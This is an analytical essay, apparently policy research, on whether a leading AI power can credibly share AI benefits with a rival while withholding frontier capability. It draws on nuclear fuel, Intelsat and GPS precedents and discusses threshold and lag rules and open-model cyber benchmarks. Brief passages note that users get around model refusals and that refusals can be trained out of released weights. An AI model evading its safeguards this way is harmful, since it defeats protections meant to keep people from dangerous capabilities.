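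The example also treats providing the service as a cost, although American companies earn money from theirs. A leader that profits from the service has less reason to end it, so ordinary subscriptions are more dependable than aid. But a government can end a profitable service too, as Washington did in June 2026.

### The better the controls, the weaker the promise

Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader could share all its research up to a certain date. This would include training methods and perhaps the weights of older models, which a withholding policy is meant to keep from rivals. The policy does allow sharing tutors, assistants and medicines, but these would leave the rival no better able to resume racing. By this reasoning, the offer is easiest to believe when it includes some of what the leader most wants to keep.

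The model includes only knowledge, however, and a real race also takes chips, electricity and engineers. If Anthropic is right that Chinese laboratories lack only compute, giving them American research would do little to preserve China's threat, and chips would do much more. In that case, Washington's licences for H200 sales come closer to Stafford and Trager's deal than any chatbot subscription would, although Washington didn't ask China to stop its frontier research in return.

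China also has its own programme, so for now its threat to race doesn't depend on what the US shares. That could change if the chip controls work as Anthropic hopes and American models lead by 12 to 24 months in 2028. A lead that large might persuade Beijing that racing was hopeless, as Amodei's 2024 bargain required. But if Beijing could no longer credibly threaten to race, Washington would have little reason to keep delivering the benefits. Nobody can say which side of the Goldilocks range 12 months falls on, because the model measures leads in discoveries rather than months and its values are not estimates.

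A rival might also enforce the promise by threatening war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company automates almost all remote work while the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless development slows. The two governments then agree to let China verify the slowdown, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains.

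That threat might be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it difficult to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop apparently harmless research, though they think it might take the risk if it saw the other side's AI rapidly improving itself. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that would justify an American race to superintelligence also make a great-power war more likely. A leader that agreed would have a selfish reason to keep its promises, but a deal that didn't depend on the danger of war would be better. China's hold over rare earths is a milder form of leverage that doesn't automatically shrink as American models improve.

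### Making the offer harder to withdraw

Patell and Guest doubt that any single measure would reassure a frightened adversary, but think several together might. The measures that could make an offer of benefits more believable differ mainly in which side they leave vulnerable.

The leader could make its offer more believable by delivering benefits in advance, since nobody can take back a vaccination or a finished hospital. But if it delivers everything first, the rival can collect the benefits and go back to racing. Smaller steps limit this risk. If the leader delivers in 20 equal parts and the rival closes a twentieth of its programme after each, neither side can lose much more than 5 per cent of the total at a time. The leader would still be tempted to stop delivering once the rival could no longer rebuild, so the rival should insist on getting most of the value before then. That leaves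 the leader with little to offer for the last and most important closures.

A stockpile could protect a rival if the leader cut off supply. If the rival needed two years to rebuild its frontier programme, two years' supply of medicines would let it do so without its patients going short, and supplying them would give away almost nothing of military value. An AI service can't be stored like this, because nobody knows what users will ask next year. The nearest equivalent is a reserve copy of the model, with chips to run it, which the rival could switch on if the service stopped. This would mean handing over the weights, so the leader would probably agree only for a model old or narrow enough to publish openly.

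An ownership share would give a rival a percentage of AI profits, which would grow with the profits and so not become trivial as a fixed sum might. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think the United States and China could agree on a split before either has won, because a state would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. They add that the winner would have no incentive to share afterwards. Their argument explains why both might sign, but the winner would still need a reason to pay.

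A shareholder's claim also depends on courts and banks that the leader may control. Western governments froze much of the Russian central bank's foreign reserves in 2022, which gives Beijing reason to worry. Patell and Guest suggest putting assets in escrow, which the leader would lose if it broke its promise and get back if it kept it. The escrow holder would have to be out of the leader's reach, and the assets would have to be worth more than a dominant leader could gain by cheating. They doubt that the penalty can easily be made that large. A leader that gives away shares also gives up money that could buy chips, and some control over its companies if the shares carry votes.

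A neutral country could run the model in its own data centres under an agreement to continue for, say, two years after a dispute. The filters would stay in place, and if the host kept its records from Washington, Chinese users would have less reason to fear American spying. But the leader would have to trust the host with the weights and rely on it to protect them from theft. The host would need the chips on its premises from the start, because Washington can stop shipments to third countries. Without American updates, the service would fall behind over the months after a dispute, but it would not stop overnight. Two years might be long enough for the rival to restart its own programme.

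**Treaty guarantees.** A treaty makes breaking a promise more damaging to the leader, since other governments would trust it less. It is also harder to undo than a letter like the one that shut down Fable 5. Patell and Guest caution, however, that American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and that a country that has become dominant may not care what others think of it. A treaty could also allow the rival to restart its programme as soon as deliveries stop, but that right would be of little use if the rival were no longer able to compete.

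Some researchers hope AI could help governments keep their word. A developer could train its models to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. Patell and Guest note that users regularly get around such refusals. An adversary would also have to be sure that no secret model existed. Chips that enforced agreed limits might do better, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

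Sharing narrow defensive models would reduce what the rival stands to lose if the promise fails. The leader could hand over the weights of a system that detects new pathogens or repairs flaws in power-grid software, and the rival would keep them even if the two countries later fell out. The pathogen detector would give the rival little offensive capability, but the repair tool would give it more because it could also find flaws in other countries' grids. Both would need updating as threats changed, and the leader could withhold the updates.

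The rival may also fear losing its nuclear deterrent, which neither tool addresses. According to Rendall and colleagues, some analysts worry that advanced AI could find a country's nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop a retaliatory strike. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to work. A rival that shared the analysts' worry would want help hiding and protecting its nuclear forces more than any tutor or medicine, and American generals would be very reluctant to provide it.

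## Earlier offers of the product without the means: nuclear fuel, satellites and navigation signals

The United States has offered other countries the use of nuclear energy, communications satellites and satellite navigation while trying to keep the underlying capabilities to itself. Many countries accepted, but several of them, including close allies, also developed their own. Declassified papers now show much of the US government's reasoning.

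### Safe and dangerous atoms

In January 1946 the US government set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to propose a way of controlling atomic energy. David Lilienthal led its panel of consultants, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department published their plan that March as the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). It would have given every dangerous activity to an international authority and left the rest to nations and companies. This went further than any of the current AI proposals, because the United States would eventually have given up its monopoly.

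*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning these into a weapon. Uranium mining therefore counted as dangerous, even though it is only the first step toward a bomb. Medical tracers and small research reactors counted as safe. The report considered large power reactors marginal, but safe if they ran on "denatured" fuel and inspectors kept some watch on their design and operation.

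Denaturing means mixing the explosive isotope with another isotope of the same element. The two behave alike chemically, so separating them requires a special plant. The mixture still produces heat in a reactor but makes a poor explosive. The consultants thought a country that seized the fuel from one such reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

The public read too much into this, so twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, wrote a clarification that the State Department released on 9 April. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, but might need only months if it already had such a plant. They concluded that denaturing would help, but that no system of control could rely on it alone. It helped less with plutonium than they hoped.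 In 1977 the US government disclosed that in 1962 it had successfully tested a device made with reactor-grade plutonium.

The safe activities also depended on the dangerous ones, which produced their denatured fuel. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one more from the dangerous plants, so the international authority would run about half of the world's nuclear power. They also expected that the boundary would need to be re-examined constantly, since it "will not stay fixed".

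In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations, adding penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The plan let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

### Atoms for Peace and the treaty

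Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech of December 1953 opened the way to a looser approach, in which national governments ran their own civilian nuclear programmes with American help. The United States supplied research reactors and fuel to more than 20 countries and trained foreign scientists. The IAEA, founded in 1957, promoted civilian uses and inspected for military ones. Washington kept weapon designs and enrichment methods secret, though American scientists published much of the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used fuel.

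Nuclear exports to India showed what could go wrong. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied the heavy water, both on condition that India use them peacefully. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel and used it in a nuclear explosion in May 1974, which it described as peaceful. The reactor ran on natural uranium, some of which turns into plutonium as the reactor runs, so the 1946 rules classed it as dangerous. The exporters had ignored those rules as well as misjudged India.

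Stafford and Trager, who use the nuclear case as the example in their theory of sharing bargains, cite three studies in which countries that received civilian technical help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually get them. These studies can't easily rule out that some governments sought the help because they already wanted a bomb. One of the three, by Matthew Fuhrmann, also found that countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were less likely to start a weapons programme.

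By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had largely agreed on a treaty that would stop the spread of nuclear weapons but offer little in return to countries without them. Those countries objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. Some had bargaining power, since American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967, and Article IV now recognised an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

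Historians disagree about how much of a bargain this was. Dane Swango, as reported by Stafford and Trager, argues that Washington had not committed to helping members and kept sharing technology with some countries outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential in persuading states without nuclear weapons to sign. After India's nuclear explosion, most suppliers made treaty membership a condition of help, and according to one study this brought some countries into the treaty. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. American security guarantees explain part of that restraint, so Article IV can't explain all of it.

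### Why a fuel guarantee looked like a loss

The treaty left the hardest question open, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. About seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Reactor fuel is about 4 per cent uranium-235, so an enrichment plant has to remove roughly 825 of the other atoms to leave seven in 175. Bomb material is about 90 per cent uranium-235, or seven atoms in eight, which means removing only another 167. Real plants lose some uranium-235 along the way, but they have still done most of the enrichment work by the time the fuel is ready for a reactor.

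In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant. (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.) Countries that renounced both technologies would have reliable access to fuel at a reasonable price. This made financial sense for a country with one or two reactors, since enrichment plants are expensive and it could already buy fuel on the market.

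Egypt, Brazil and South Africa were among the countries that objected. They had given up nuclear weapons in return for a right to the peaceful technology, and now the suppliers wanted them to give up part of that right too. The proposal would also have added a second permanent division, between countries that make fuel and countries that buy it. Buyers could normally get fuel anyway, so the guarantee protected them only against a rare cut-off, in exchange for a lasting commitment not to make their own.

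Past cut-offs made the guarantee less convincing. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but in 1978 Congress barred such exports unless the buyer opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors. India refused, and France took over the supply in 1982. India had given Congress a strong reason to act, but other buyers could see that a new law had overridden an existing contract.

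Allies also had doubts about relying on American supply. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to build enrichment plants together, and France set up the Eurodif consortium in 1973. In 1974 the American government stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, which confirmed the allies' decisions more than it caused them.

Iran bought a stake in Eurodif in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution, and Iranian officials have often cited this to defend enriching at home. Iran kept enriching even after Russia supplied fuel for its only large power reactor. A government that only wanted electricity would have had little reason to do that, or to keep its main enrichment plant secret until exiles revealed it in 2002. Still, the Eurodif dispute gave Tehran an argument that other countries found reasonable.

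The IAEA fuel bank began in 2006, when the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity, offered $50 million with backing from the investor Warren Buffett. The agency's board approved the bank in 2010, and since 2019 it has held 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large reactor for about three years. A country that loses its supply for political reasons can buy from the bank at market prices if it complies with inspections. Dropping the condition that buyers renounce enrichment made the bank acceptable, but it also meant that they made no promise of restraint.

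The United Arab Emirates did accept the stricter bargain in 2009, when it renounced enrichment and reprocessing in an agreement with the United States. A South Korean company won the contract for its four reactors. The UAE had no enrichment industry to give up and relied on the United States for its security. The agreement also let it ask to renegotiate if the United States gave a neighbour better terms, which suggests it cared about its standing as well as its fuel supply.

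### A share in Intelsat, but no competing satellite

In August 1964 the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, an organisation that ran a single worldwide system of communications satellites. Members bought shares and could use the system for telephone and television traffic. Comsat, the American company that managed it, began with 61 per cent of the shares, while all of Europe had 30 per cent. Members voted in proportion to their shares, so Comsat had a veto. Most of the manufacturing went to American firms, and by 1972 Americans had supplied about half of Intelsat's capital but received 92 per cent of its spending.

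Washington encouraged other countries to use communications satellites but not to build them. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965), President Johnson's government decided against help that would significantly encourage foreign satellites. Six months later, *NSAM 342* (1966) instructed agencies to help poorer countries build ground stations, which would bring them into Intelsat as users.

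The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) set out the line in more detail. Officials could refuse requests for satellites, rockets, their components, engineering drawings, manufacturing methods and launches, but only if the item was critical to a satellite capability and the buyer would use it in a way that conflicted with the single global system or, for military satellites, with American defence arrangements. They "need not rely on the intention stated by the requestor" when judging that use. Ground stations and ordinary scientific publications were exempt. The line therefore protected Intelsat's position as well as national security, which makes it a useful precedent for Chinese complaints about AI.

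A rocket that can put a satellite in orbit can, with changes, carry a warhead. Even so, the historian John Krige writes in a chapter for NASA, some American officials in 1966 wanted to help ELDO, Europe's struggling organisation for building a civilian rocket, partly because money and engineers that went into a satellite launcher would not go into missiles. They hoped France in particular would work on upper stages fuelled by liquid hydrogen, which were of little use for its solid-fuelled nuclear missiles. Opponents feared that the help would leak into the French missile programme anyway, or create a competitor for Intelsat. Washington made ELDO an offer that summer, but the officials who wanted to relax the limits on technology eventually lost the argument.

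France and West Germany had more ambitious plans, and on 6 June 1967 they signed a convention to build a communications satellite, Symphonie. AAAR (2014), a French account of the project, lists cost-sharing and the chance to hold back West German cooperation with the United States among its attractions for France.

The project's directors asked NASA in 1968 to launch two satellites. In October NASA agreed to launch them for a fee, provided both sides understood that the satellites were experimental. The directors took this to mean that the United States would not launch a commercial successor, so they chose ELDO's Europa rocket, though it was more expensive and less certain to work.

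Meanwhile Intelsat's members were negotiating new rules, including whether a group of countries could run a regional system. In October 1970 an American under secretary of state, Alexis Johnson, told the Europeans that Washington would launch a satellite for such a system unless Intelsat's members found against it, which the Europeans took to require a two-thirds vote. In February 1971 he said that two-thirds would have to vote in favour. Intelsat had 77 members, so the Europeans now needed 52 votes in favour, whereas on their reading of the earlier rule they had needed only 26 members not to vote against them. Comsat and the American aerospace industry had pressed for the change.

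The American launch terms kept changing. NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971), an internal memorandum of 12 August, records a proposal by Johnson to guarantee a launch if two-thirds approved or, failing that, if the United States did not object. In September Washington gave a firmer assurance that no longer depended on Europe helping to pay for the Space Shuttle, though regional systems still needed Intelsat's approval. In 1972 the United States refused to support a European system that would also serve North Africa and the Middle East.

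The Europa rocket failed on a test flight in November 1971, and the Europeans cancelled it in April 1973. On 31 July, ministers from ten countries approved a replacement, later named Ariane. ArianeGroup, which makes the rocket, says in *The genesis of Ariane 1* that Europe built its own launcher because the United States refused to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, also credited Symphonie with helping to bring about Ariane, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*.

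The ministers chose Ariane almost a year before the final agreement to launch Symphonie in June 1974, and they did so despite the assurance of 1971. But the Europeans had known since 1968 that NASA expected the satellite to remain experimental, and the terms had changed several times since then. France also wanted independence from the United States for military and political reasons, and Europa's failure had left it without a rocket. Its partners approved Ariane in a deal that gave West Germany the lead on Spacelab, a laboratory to fly on the Shuttle, and Britain the lead on a maritime satellite. American terms alone probably would not have produced Ariane, but they were its supporters' best argument.

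European governments were willing to pay more for independence. In December 1971 they agreed to prefer European rockets as long as these cost no more than 125 per cent of the foreign price. If the United States refused a launch, they would pay whatever a European rocket cost.

NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975, and France and Germany could use them only for experimental and humanitarian purposes (Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*). Europe's Ariane rocket first flew in December 1979. Intelsat, whose market the American restrictions had protected, was an early customer. It placed its first order in 1977, according to a recollection in Via Satellite by the man who proposed the company that sells Ariane launches, or in 1978, according to other accounts. By the mid-1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market.

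Britain, by contrast, argued from 1966 that Europe should rely on American rockets, and most of Intelsat's members never considered building their own. Japan received rocket technology as well as launches. American companies supplied the technology under a 1969 agreement, and Japan used and adapted it for more than 20 years. But the terms kept Japan from launching other countries' satellites without American consent, so it designed the H-II, which first flew in 1994, without American technology. By sharing some of its rocket technology, the United States had delayed an independent Japanese rocket, but Japan still wanted one.

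### A blurred signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) seems to be the ideal case for a leading country that wants to share a technology's benefits while withholding the technology. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own position, and a receiver on the ground calculates where it is from how long the signals from several satellites took to arrive. Users don't have to send anything back or pay for the signal, and using it doesn't teach them how to build a satellite. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilians everywhere free use of the signal.

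The American military still worried that an enemy would use the civilian GPS signal to guide missiles, so from 1990 it deliberately varied the signal's timing. An error of a millionth of a second puts a receiver off by about 300 metres, so small variations were enough to throw off civilian positions by up to about 100 metres. Military receivers had keys that removed the error.

The degradation lost its value because anyone with a fixed receiver at a known location could measure it. A station on the coast might find that one satellite appears 60 metres too far away. It could broadcast that correction, and a nearby ship, whose receiver has almost the same error, could subtract it. The US Coast Guard began to run such a service in the 1990s, so one part of the American government was correcting an error that another part introduced deliberately. The policy also hurt the military during the Gulf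 War of 1990–91. American troops used civilian receivers because they didn't have enough military ones, so the Pentagon switched the degradation off for a time.

President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000, and civilian accuracy improved up to tenfold overnight. By then the military had shown that it could deny the signal in one region instead of degrading it worldwide.

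Russia, Europe and China nonetheless all have systems of their own. The Soviet Union launched its first GLONASS navigation satellite in 1982, for the same military reasons as the Americans. Russia let the system decay to a handful of working satellites by 2001. It might then have settled for the free American signal, but it spent a decade restoring the full set of 24.

China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020. Its armed forces could hardly plan a war over Taiwan around a signal the United States might jam. In 2003 China also pledged €200 million to join Europe's Galileo system, but the Europeans excluded it from the encrypted government service, and China continued with BeiDou.

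European governments approved Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, so poor accuracy can't have been the main reason. They wanted a civilian-run service and work for European industry, and they did not want the Pentagon to have final control over a signal that airlines and power grids would depend on. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, had written to NATO defence ministers in December 2001 to object, partly because a second signal would make it harder to deny navigation to an enemy. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their signals work together. Galileo began service in December 2016, at a cost of roughly €10 billion, and many phones now use it alongside GPS.

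### What decided who built their own

| | Nuclear fuel | Satellite communications | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How cleanly use separates from capability | Partly. Fuel makes a poor explosive, but the plant that makes it can make bomb material | Cleanly for ground stations, poorly for rockets | Almost completely, though a missile can use the signal |
| How easily the leader can stop supply | Slowly. Reactors run for a year or more on one load, and buyers can stockpile | At once for a new launch. Member governments shared control of Intelsat's satellites | At once in a region, but other users there lose it too |
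| Cost of an alternative | High, and political trouble as well | High, though ten countries shared the cost of Ariane | Billions, and 14 years for Galileo |
| Who built or kept their own | Friends (Britain, France, West Germany), neutrals and rivals | Friends (France and its partners, later Japan) and the Soviet Union | Friends (the European Union) and rivals (Russia, China) |

When a product could be shared without the means of making it, the leader could offer it safely, but the offer did little to persuade others to do without the capability. GPS signals are the easiest of the three products to share this way, and every major power that could afford an alternative to GPS has one. A finished AI benefit such as a medicine would be about as easy to share without the underlying AI, and the leader could offer it on the same terms without expecting the rival to stop its own research.

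Cost explains more about which countries built their own systems. Dozens accepted Intelsat or GPS and did not build an alternative, because a rocket or a set of satellites would have taken too much of their budget. Rich countries that could share the cost with partners were more likely to build. The leader's ability to cut supply mattered most where it had already done so or changed the terms of supply, as with Tarapur and Symphonie. But Europe built Galileo even though the United States had never switched off GPS for Europe.

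The builders' aims depended partly on their relations with the United States. France and Germany wanted to sell satellite services and have a say in the rules, and they would probably have accepted American launches for longer on better terms. Japan accepted them for two decades. No terms would have satisfied the Soviet Union and China for military use, because the supplier was the country they were preparing to fight.

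The leader's main rival did not give up the capability in exchange for the product in any of these cases. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan and built its own bombs, rockets and navigation satellites. The NPT, the most successful bargain, worked partly because the Soviet Union helped write it and was among the countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Following that precedent, Washington and Beijing might agree on limits for third countries and offer them AI services in return. The precedent gives much less support to an American offer of such services to China in return for stopping its own frontier AI development.

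### Where the comparison with AI fails

Uranium gave the control of nuclear energy a natural starting point. The State Department consultants of 1946 noted that it was indispensable, and that control would be vastly harder if clay or iron could be used instead. Chips, which take uranium's place in O'Keefe's Chips for Peace, have many more harmless uses than uranium. A government can refuse nearly all requests for bomb-grade uranium without harming hospitals, but it can't do the same with chips.

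A trained model also differs from fuel because its weights can be copied for almost nothing and never run out. A reactor uses up its fuel, so the supplier gets regular chances to inspect and to refuse more. Denaturing has no good equivalent for models either. Undoing it in 1946 took a large industrial plant and at least a year, whereas anyone with a model's weights can train away its refusals on a modest number of chips. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data comes closer, but nobody has shown that it would hold up against a well-funded state for years.

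An AI service is harder for a foreign government to accept than GPS. A GPS receiver only receives signals, but a ministry that uses an American assistant has to send it questions and documents. The provider can also refuse one ministry while serving another. The leading country can therefore cut off supply much more precisely than by jamming GPS across a region, which gives users more reason to fear a cutoff.

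Receiving GPS signals did not help engineers build BeiDou, but a coding assistant can help a laboratory build a more advanced one, so offering the product gives away some of the ability to make it. On the other hand, a country whose programmers have good foreign tools may feel less need to develop its own.

Ariane took more than six years from approval to first flight, and Galileo took more than 14 years to open. Both were still worth having because the orbits and the customers were still there. If AI progress gives an early leader a permanent lead, a government that waited to see whether the offer was reliable could not catch up later, so it has more reason to build its own AI from the start. If progress levels off and the technology spreads, a government can accept foreign services now and build its own later, as Japan did with rockets.

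## Does the line hold as capabilities grow?

Reactor fuel did much the same job in 1980 as in 1960, so a rule about who could make it stayed relevant for decades. AI models improve within months, so a leader needs a rule that sets where the dividing line runs today and whether and how it should move next year.

O'Keefe's Chips for Peace uses a fixed capability threshold, while CNAS's "subfrontier" compute comes close to a lag rule, which is based on age. The two can look alike when the leader announces its policy, but they soon diverge.

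### Eight times in a year

Suppose the length of task that the best systems can complete doubles every four months. Suppose also that the best system today can do jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and that the leader sets its fixed threshold there. With three doublings a year, the frontier would grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two.

| Months from now | Best system | Offer under the fixed threshold | Offer under a one-year lag rule |
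|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| 12 | 64 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 24 | 512 hours | 8 hours | 64 hours |

After one year under the fixed threshold, the shared system can do jobs only an eighth as long as the best system can, and after two years only a sixty-fourth as long. By then the best system can do about 13 weeks of skilled work, while the rival's hospitals and accountants still get help only with jobs that take a day. Most jobs between those lengths are ordinary, such as rewriting a booking system, so the threshold blocks more and more harmless uses.

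Under the lag rule, the offer stays at an eighth of the frontier and keeps improving, but the leader releases each dangerous ability a year after it first appears. Suppose systems could break into a well-run company's network unaided once they managed 16-hour tasks. The best system would reach that length in month 4, and the leader would release the ability in month 16 whether or not companies had improved their defences. Under the fixed threshold, the leader would never release it.

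The fixed threshold is more generous than the lag rule for the first year and less generous after that. A government that wanted to look open while conceding little in the long run would choose the threshold.

The actual pace is uncertain. In November 2025 AISI, the British testing institute, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). With a one-year lag, the recipient's AI could complete tasks about a third as long as the frontier's at the slower pace, and about a sixth as long at the faster one. A leader that fixed its lag in November would by February have been offering far less than it intended. METR, a nonprofit that tracks AI on software tasks, estimated a doubling time of about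 4.2 months for those tasks, close to the figure in the illustration.

Task length is also a poor measure of danger. It records how long a person would need for the jobs a system completes at a given success rate, such as 80 per cent, but not how much harm those jobs could do. Moving a hospital's records to a new database might take weeks and threaten nobody, while correctly answering one question about a virus might take a specialist ten minutes and be very dangerous. AISI warns that its figures don't show when AI will reach particular danger thresholds or how it will perform against defended company networks. The tests can also become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of the institute's longest tasks, even with a cap on how much text they could process.

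### Thresholds for models, lags for chips

AI companies mostly use fixed thresholds. Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needs strong safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, as its first High model for cybersecurity. Seven months later, on 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model.

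OpenAI would have had little new to sell after February if it had refused to sell anything graded High. Instead, it sells Astra widely without the strongest cyber functions. Anthropic does much the same with its biological thresholds, which separate help with known weapons from help with new ones. At both companies, crossing a threshold mainly triggers more safeguards. The models on general sale can therefore keep up with the frontier while the threshold stays fixed, provided that they run on the company's own computers and the filters work.

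The filtered part of the offer falls behind, as expected from the illustration. Anthropic, for example, still uses Opus 4.8 for blocked cyber requests. A company can also change a threshold that it sets for itself. Anthropic's August revision of its threshold for novel weapons may have been an improvement, but a rival that had accepted an offer based on the old wording would have had no say in it.

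Washington treats chips as goods that can be sold to China once they are some years old. In November, Trump told Fox News that "in two years or three years" he would let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China, because something better would have replaced them. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* notes that his term ends in January 2029, so the decision would be his successor's if it took three years. Trump described the H200, the best chip China can buy now, as "semi-obsolete".

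This is a very loose lag rule. Nvidia began selling Blackwells in quantity around the start of 2025, so they would be about four or five years old by then. Washington cleared the H200 for China less than two years after Nvidia started shipping it. Trump also said that Blackwells would be obsolete in another year, which doesn't explain why China should wait two or three. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill that two senators have attached to the annual defence package, would bar Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months but wouldn't require anyone to allow them afterwards. In early December Trump said that two coming Nvidia chips would surpass Blackwell and that China should not get the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell*. If he meant the new chips, that is consistent with keeping China a generation behind, but Beijing could hardly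 plan around either remark.

A chip also becomes more useful as training methods improve. If training compute needs keep halving every eight months, as CNAS estimates, one Blackwell chip could in three years do training work that takes about 23 today. The leader would have the same improved methods and better chips, so it would stay ahead. But if the concern is that a rival could reach a particular dangerous capability, a chip too dangerous to sell in 2026 would be more dangerous in 2029.

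A leader that wanted a lag rule would have to decide how far ahead is far enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large the American lead should be and getting no clear answer. Qian concludes from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way will always have a reason to postpone the next release.

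### How far behind the others are

Neither rule can keep a capability scarce once somebody else has published it. Open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by months, and most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese. Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares open and closed models on an index that combines many tests, and lists its successive estimates in *Open-weight models*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how recent open models performed on 70 short hacking tasks and in attacks on a set of simulated networks. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model from the pattern of right and wrong answers, then finds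 which earlier American model had the same ability.

| Source and date | What it compared | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open with closed models | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | Five fields, including hacking, science and mathematics | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open with closed models | General ability | 4 months on average |
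| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with American models | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its account open models have been catching up in hacking. Epoch's general estimate of the gap rose slightly over a similar period.

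The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them weren't public, so DeepSeek could not have trained on their answers. *How far behind are open models* likewise found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. I trust the longer estimates more for general ability, though outsiders can't check the non-public tests, and CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments.

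Scores can also make the gap look smaller than it is. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model only 3 per cent behind on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles (81.1 against 83.4), down from 15 per cent earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). These scores give little indication of how long the Chinese company would need to catch up, or whether its model can carry out an attack.

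The gap also widens and narrows with each release, so a policy of withholding frontier AI has to work even when the gap is narrowest. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September.

A model's average score also doesn't show how good it is at a particular skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious outcome was a model running its own code on the target. The most cyber-capable models did this in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did, although it scored higher than GLM-5.2 overall. A country that feared only this outcome would have had little reason to worry about Kimi K3 in July.

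It would not have relaxed for long, because Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. In Anthropic's tests, the model built working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The American government estimates, according to the same report, that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in alarming people about open models, but the government's estimate also suggests that the gap is small. Irregular, a security research firm, found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test.

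### How long a refusal can last

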